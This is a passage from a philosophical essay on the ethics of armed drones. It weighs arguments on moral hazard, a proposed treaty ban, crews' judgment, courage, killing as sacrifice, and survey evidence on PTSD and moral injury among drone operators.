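Chapa's reply that such wars still put people at risk does not defeat the argument, which assumes only that leaders face weaker consequences for using force. A pilot's private distress will not lose a president many votes, and in a strike with no troops nearby, voters have nobody else on the American side to worry about. Chapa seems to have recognized the argument's strength, because in a footnote to the 2014 essay he called it "one of the stronger arguments" against remote warfare and said it was well grounded in the just war tradition.

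The book does little more to answer this objection, which Chapa himself called one of the stronger ones. Publishers Weekly complained that he shies away from the question of whether drones will lead to "more wars more often". In a review published by the Independent Institute, Christopher Coyne noted that the book is about conduct in war. Rinehart, in The Strategy Bridge, wished Chapa had said whether the United States had used drones ethically in the War on Terror. As a serving officer, Chapa may have good reasons not to assess his government's decisions to fight.

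Strike counts from Pakistan don't establish that drones make the use of force more frequent. Van der Linden reports 51 strikes there under President Bush and 370 under Obama by September 2015. But the annual number peaked at 128 in 2010 and fell to 13 in the first eight months of 2015, when the United States still had plenty of drones, so their availability can't be the whole explanation. The totals also don't show how many of these strikes crewed aircraft would have carried out if the United States had no drones.

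Van der Linden's other example is the 2011 intervention in Libya. NATO needed no ground troops, and he thinks this helped Obama announce the operation without asking Congress to authorise it. That is plausible, but NATO also fought over Kosovo in 1999 without a ground invasion, and the United States did not arm the Predator until after September 2001. Any weapon that keeps a country's own people safe can create the temptation to use force. I think the moral hazard is probably real, but these cases don't show how much of it is due to drones.

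### Van der Linden's case for a ban

Van der Linden wants an international treaty against all armed drones. He expects other states to copy the American practice of killing suspected terrorists abroad, and he doubts that they will choose their targets carefully, given how the United States chose its own. He thinks banning only autonomous weapons, which select targets without a human operator, would not be enough, because they will differ little from advanced remote-controlled weapons and states will use them when they find it necessary.

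Van der Linden admits that these are predictions, whereas states that own drones see the benefits now. The case for a treaty would be stronger if killing by drone were wrong in itself. He does not think the lack of risk makes it wrong, since people who launch cruise missiles from ships are just as safe and cause less unease. He argues that drones differ because of the long surveillance before the strike. In August 2009 a drone killed Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, on a rooftop where he was receiving an intravenous drip. His wife and her parents died with him. Van der Linden says that an operator who has watched a man as a patient, a mourner or a father, and then kills him in that role, is attacking the person instead of the threat he poses.

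This captures something disturbing about such killings, but it does not support a total ban. Van der Linden concedes that the strike would not have been inherently wrong if Mehsud had been meeting his lieutenants or visiting a bomb laboratory, which sounds like a rule about when to strike. Preferring the cruise missile is also odd, because it would have killed the same sick man and his family without anyone watching them first.

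### What a safe crew can do

Chapa thinks one of the best features of drones is that their crews can watch for a long time from safety. He contrasts this with the 1998 cruise missile attack on Osama bin Laden. The missiles took hours to arrive, and nobody could recall them. Bin Laden had planned to be at the target, near Khost, but on the way he decided to go to Kabul instead.

A drone crew can keep watching until the last moment and decide not to fire. Chapa interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff in March 2019. One pilot described a firefight between forces about 75 metres apart. The controller on the ground, confused and under fire, gave the crew his own side's position as the target, and the crew noticed the mistake. Another pilot said it was easier to stay calm and see the whole situation from a control station than from a cockpit. In an earlier study by Colonel Joseph Campo,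 22 of more than a hundred crew members said they had stopped or delayed a strike that felt wrong. All 22 believed that following orders would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other collateral damage.

In the book, Chapa uses the term "judgment gap" for the distance between where people exercise judgment and where it takes effect. For drone crews this gap is small, even though the physical distance is huge. According to Christopher Kuennen's 2023 review in *Joint Force Quarterly*, Chapa warns that AI-enabled weapons could widen the gap, for instance if bomber crews launch AI-enabled cruise missiles from far away instead of flying to the target.

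The interviews show that crews can intervene, but not how often they fail to, since crews may never learn about the mistakes they missed. Chapa says that he was not trying to draw quantitative conclusions, and he quotes General Stanley McChrystal's warning that people who watch a flat screen *think* they know what is going on. In one of his best stories, a crew realised that two suspected bomb-layers were children clearing sticks from a culvert, but that crew was aboard its aircraft rather than flying a drone. The story supports his claim that drone crews' judgment is much like that of other aircrews, but not the claim that safety improves judgment.

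How careful a crew can be also depends on its commanders. Van der Linden estimates, from the lowest casualty counts, that civilians made up about 22 per cent of those killed by drones in Pakistan in 2009 and about 3 per cent in 2015. He takes the fall as a sign that the United States was not careful enough at first. It also suggests that drones can be used with much more restraint than they sometimes have been. But this does not answer Kreps and Kaag, because a crew that can refuse a shot that looks wrong still has no say in whether the country should be fighting. Greater restraint may even strengthen their case, since leaders will find it easier to start a campaign if they can promise the public that few civilians will die.

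## Is killing from safety dishonourable, or can it be a sacrifice?

A drone crew might be acting dishonourably even if its strike wrongs nobody. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Colonel M. Shane Riza of the US Air Force argued that remotely piloted aircraft and robotic weapons threaten the service's warrior ethos.

Riza is partly concerned with how the work affects the crews. Someone at a base in Nevada may kill a man during a shift and be home for dinner. Riza calls this the "two-worlds phenomenon" and describes it as a "constant yo-yo of emotion", as quoted in Christian Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*.

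Chapa and Blair (2016) replied to Riza in the same journal with *The Just Warrior Ethos*. David Blair had flown gunships over Iraq before flying the Predator. The two criticised Riza's method and argued that he had misunderstood both the place of drones in military history and the risks involved. They also drew on early just war thinkers to propose their own ethos, based on humility, charity and war as a last resort.

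A drone pilot can live up to the ideals of charity and humility as fully as an infantryman can. Charity, in the old Christian sense of love for one's neighbour, depends on whom the killing protects and has little to do with the killer's own danger. Humility rules out killing for personal glory, which Blair and Chapa thought could damage the soul. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House 2017) recalls that argument and adds that it leaves room for pride in skilled work. Commanders presented each strike as a team's achievement, partly because competition for fame would have undermined the cooperation crews relied on. The ideal of last resort is harder to apply because a pilot does not decide whether the country goes to war, so for him it can mean little more than reluctance to kill.

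Riza could accept all three ideals, though, and still ask what has happened to courage.

### Courage without danger

Chapa's 2022 book rejects the idea that war is a duel. Drone crews lack the romance of a pilot who meets an enemy in the air, as Cronshaw says in his review, but they may still be defending their political community. Yvonne Chiu, whose work Olsthoorn discusses, thinks soldiers who refuse to shoot an easy target make a category mistake, because war does not have to give both sides an equal chance. Their mercy may prolong the war and lead to more deaths.

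Chapa still thinks that crews need the martial virtues of courage, loyalty and honour, which help soldiers keep their humanity. A Predator pilot, like a soldier in ancient Greece, must learn "to kill but to remain whole". According to Cronshaw, Chapa means moral courage, which is doing what is required despite the consequences. Crews owe loyalty to the troops they support on the other side of the world, and respect to the people in the target area. They also need extra practical wisdom because they often have to judge ambiguous situations.

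A crew member needs moral courage to refuse a strike that a superior wants, but a nurse needs it just as much to report a dangerous surgeon, so it is hard to base a *warrior* ethos on that virtue. The philosopher Rob Sparrow has pointed out that surgeons, paramedics and ambulance drivers also make life-and-death decisions. Chapa replies in his thesis that these people set out to save lives, whereas soldiers often set out to take them. That does distinguish soldiers, but it seems to give them a special need for restraint more than for courage.

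Olsthoorn reaches this conclusion himself. He thinks that drones make physical courage largely obsolete, and that the essential military virtues are justice and temperance. He tests this view on Walzer's rule that soldiers must accept some danger to spare civilians. Walzer wants them to take this risk partly to show that they are sincere. But a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and may give its crew a better view. If an air force sent a pilot in person to prove his courage, it might endanger him and more of the people below.

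This answers the charge of cowardice fairly well. A coward avoids a danger he ought to face, and a pilot whose presence over the battlefield would help nobody is not doing that. Olsthoorn still takes the public's unease seriously. Even if riskless killing is not inherently wrong, people who find it repugnant may stop supporting a war. He thinks armed forces should explain why they use drones, rather than insist that drones are much like other aircraft.

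### The argument from sacrifice

Clearing someone of cowardice is not much of a compliment. Chapa claimed more for drone crews in his 2018 article "Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Risk, and Killing as Sacrifice". The argument has two premises:

1. A pilot who kills remotely in defence of another person risks psychological harm.
2. The pilot's motive is, to a significant degree, something other than self-interest.

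Chapa concludes that killing from safety can be an act of sacrifice when it is done to defend others. That condition matters because a secret policeman may also have nightmares about what he did for his country, and few people would admire him. So the argument depends on Chapa's account of when killing is just and cannot replace it.

The second premise is plausible in many cases. Blair and House say that the choice for a drone crew is "kill or someone else will be killed". Crews celebrate most when they have saved troops under fire, whom they sometimes meet later. Since the premise requires only a significant motive, a pilot who also likes the pay can satisfy it.

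A sacrifice arguably also requires that the person know what he may lose. Enemark quotes an interview in which Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator who aimed a drone's camera and laser, said "I was never prepared to take a life". If nobody warned Bryant of the danger, he suffered for other people's sake, but it is less clear that he sacrificed anything.

Chapa also returns to a point from his 2014 essay, that pilots are already about as far from their targets as the earth allows, so only their view of the target can still improve. He uses this point against both the view that the drone is one more step in a long retreat from the enemy and the view that it is a revolution. The claim about distance is slightly loose, since the 7,000 miles in his book's subtitle is only a little over half the distance between opposite sides of the globe, but a crew would hardly notice the extra miles.

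The Independent Institute's review quotes Chapa as writing that drones have "tremendously reduced visual distances" while increasing physical ones. He expects this to change how killing affects pilots, and eventually how everyone thinks about killing and distance.

The prediction contradicts David Grossman's well-known theory. In *On Killing*, he argued that killing becomes easier with distance, as it did for bomber crews in the Second World War who never saw the people they burned. Jai Galliott extended the theory to drones and argued that they make killing easiest of all. Enemark objects that distance makes killing easier only when it dulls the senses, and a drone's camera sharpens them. Blair and House likewise think the difficulty depends on how clearly and for how long a crew sees the target, which makes a Reaper crew more like a sniper than an artilleryman.

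But Blair and House also noticed that some strikes troubled crews *less* the better the crews knew the target. They distinguish "tragic" enemies, who fight for understandable reasons, from "malicious" ones such as the Islamic State's leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Killing a tragic enemy gets harder as the crew gets to know him. With a malicious enemy, the strain rises at first and then falls as the crew learns what he has done. Blair and House base this on what they saw while working with crews, and they offer no measurements. If they are right, better cameras will not always make killing more harmful to the killer.

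### How often are crews harmed?

The first premise is partly a question of fact. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues invited Predator and Reaper crews across the continental United States to complete an anonymous online survey. About half did so, or 1,084 people. Of these, 47 (4.3%) reported symptoms that matched the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Estimates for troops returning from deployment are usually 10–18%. The researchers also cite a yearly rate of about 3.5% among American adults, which is not far below the crews' rate, although a symptom survey and a population estimate are not strictly comparable.

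Crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week or had been in the post for over two years were more likely to meet the criteria, so some of the strain may come from long hours rather than from killing.

Later studies report similar results. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, cite a 2019 Air Force survey in which 6.2% met the criteria for PTSD. They also examined the records of 2,856 enlisted Army operators from 2012 to 2014. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of them, against 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers. After adjustment for differences such as age and combat experience, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was still 34% lower. These figures may understate PTSD among operators, because those who want to keep their jobs have a reason to hide symptoms and operators were less likely to be screened.

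Using Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, Kieffer and Stahlman found that drone pilots had a lower risk of mental health disorders than personnel in the service's other occupations, but a higher risk of sleep disorders. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) found that 41 Israeli operators had average depression and anxiety scores below the levels for a diagnosis, though the sample was very small.

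*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that PTSD is at least as common among operators as among some combat troops. However, it misreports the Army study's rate as 8.2%. Its more useful finding is that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only watch, even though their rates of PTSD may not differ. Surveys that mix the two groups could hide some of the harm that killing does.

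According to Cronshaw, Chapa's own book challenges both the popular story that crews have PTSD and the story that they treat killing like a PlayStation game. The figures are enough to support the first premise, which requires only *some* risk, but they do not show that the risk is large or that killing causes it.

Better evidence may come soon. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) describes a Pentagon study that will compare PTSD, moral injury and burnout in drone personnel, other aircrews and troops in non-flying combat roles. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the 2026 defence act includes the study. The results are due within a year of the act becoming law, around the end of 2026.

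### The moral cost of a justified killing

PTSD may be the wrong thing to measure in drone crews. Enemark explains that PTSD typically follows fear for one's own life, whereas moral injury comes from guilt or shame about harm to others. A crew that was never in danger could easily suffer moral injury without developing PTSD. Moral injury does not require wrongdoing. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* notes that people can feel they have violated their own moral beliefs even when they followed the rules of engagement.

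In his 2019 essay for The Strategy Bridge, Chapa describes a Reaper crew that was following a senior terrorist facilitator in Afghanistan in early 2015. The man was walking with a boy who appeared to be his son. The crew waited until the man was alone and killed him. Then they watched the boy return and put the pieces of his father's body back together. The pilot, who had a son of about the same age, asked someone else to take over and left the cockpit.

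Chapa thinks the strike was just and that telling the pilot he had killed a "bad guy" would not have helped much. He wants units to teach some moral philosophy, so that crews can work out whom a strike protects and understand that its purpose is not punishment. He also wants them to expect what he calls a "moral remainder", the badness left over when a killing is justified. He describes bearing it as part of the sacrifice soldiers make.

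Chapa defends this idea in the fifth chapter of his thesis. He argues that the badness of death counts in full for everyone, whereas philosophers such as Lazar and McMahan hold that harm to a liable attacker counts for less than harm to an innocent person.

He compares two cases. In the first, two enemy soldiers have crept aboard a civilian cargo ship to shoot one of Jason's comrades. Jason can stop them by killing both, or by killing the ship's innocent captain, which would leave them harmlessly adrift. Jason should kill the two soldiers. In the second, Theresa sees two rocks falling from a cliff and can vaporise only one. The wind dislodged one rock, which will kill two people, and a murderer pushed the other, which will kill one person. Most people think she should save the two, even though this allows a murder.

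Chapa thinks a wrong weighs more heavily in the decision of someone who would commit it than in the decision of someone who would only fail to prevent it. Jason would be wrongfully killing the captain himself, whereas Theresa would not be killing anyone. So although Jason's case seems to show that the soldiers' deaths count for less, each death can be just as bad in his case as in hers.

This seems to imply that Theresa should let two murderers kill an innocent person if she could stop them only by killing both. If the murderers' deaths count in full, she would cause two deaths to prevent one death and one wrong that others would commit. The case of the rocks suggests that the extra death matters more than that wrong. Few people would accept that she should let the victim die, and the chapter does not discuss the case.

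A safer claim is that an attacker's death counts for something, but less than a victim's. That is enough to explain why the coalition was right in 1991 to warn Iraqi soldiers to abandon their vehicles before it bombed the vehicles. It also makes sense of what the Vietnam veteran Karl Marlantes, whom Chapa quotes, said about the people he killed to save fellow marines: "I don't feel guilty. I feel sad."

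The evidence that justified killing causes moral injury is weaker. Chapa cites a study of combat veterans by Sheila Frankfurt. Among those who reported an act that violated their moral beliefs, the share who named killing an enemy combatant is 22% in the thesis but 31%, or 32 out of 102, in the essay. Frankfurt was not studying drone crews, so we can't infer much about them from either figure. A person can also regard an act as a violation without suffering lasting harm from it. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 people reported a morally challenging situation on deployment, but only eight scored high enough to count as morally injured.

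### What the crews' suffering can justify

Enemark takes the danger of moral injury as seriously as Chapa does, but he uses it as a reason for restraint. He suggests three causes: crews face no physical risk, so they may feel they have not earned a soldier's permission to kill; they move between war and home every day; and the camera makes it hard to forget that the target is a person. He expects the danger to be greatest in targeted killings, where nobody needs immediate rescue. Bryant described killing a group of sleeping men as "cowardly murder", although they had been carrying explosives.

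If crews do suffer this way, a government cannot justify choosing drones on the grounds that they spare its own people all harm. This suffering is a good reason to avoid unnecessary strikes, but a weaker reason to send a crewed aircraft instead, because its pilot could die and might also suffer moral injury.

Enemark's first cause is also a problem for the argument from sacrifice. Crews may feel guilty because they believe a soldier must risk his life before he may kill, but Chapa thinks this belief is mistaken. The more of them he persuades, the fewer will suffer and the less they will sacrifice. That would be a good result, but it suggests that a crew's honour should not depend on how much killing hurts them.

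Psychological harm is also not usually comparable to death. According to the accounts of death that Chapa discusses in his thesis, dying young is so bad because it takes away all the good years a person would have had. A psychological injury can ruin those years, but some people recover. The comparison is closer when the chance of death is very small. A drone pilot today may well be more likely to develop PTSD than a bomber pilot was to die over Kosovo. But the bomber pilot also risked psychological harm, so this does not make the drone pilot's job more dangerous.

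Chapa also calls such a killing both a sacrifice and a duty, and the two descriptions are in tension. People often keep the word "sacrifice" for acts beyond duty, such as throwing oneself on a grenade. But they also use it of conscripts who died in battles they had no right to avoid, so an act can be both. The remaining difficulty is that a heavy psychological burden would cancel an ordinary rescuer's duty to kill, while if the burden is light, "sacrifice" sounds too grand. A soldier's oath removes this difficulty because it binds the soldier even when the burden is heavy.

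Even for soldiers, Chapa's premises show only that the pilot takes a risk. Most drone crew members in the surveys did not meet the criteria for PTSD. It would be odd to say that a pilot who fires to save a platoon and sleeps soundly afterwards has made a sacrifice, though he was perhaps willing to make one.
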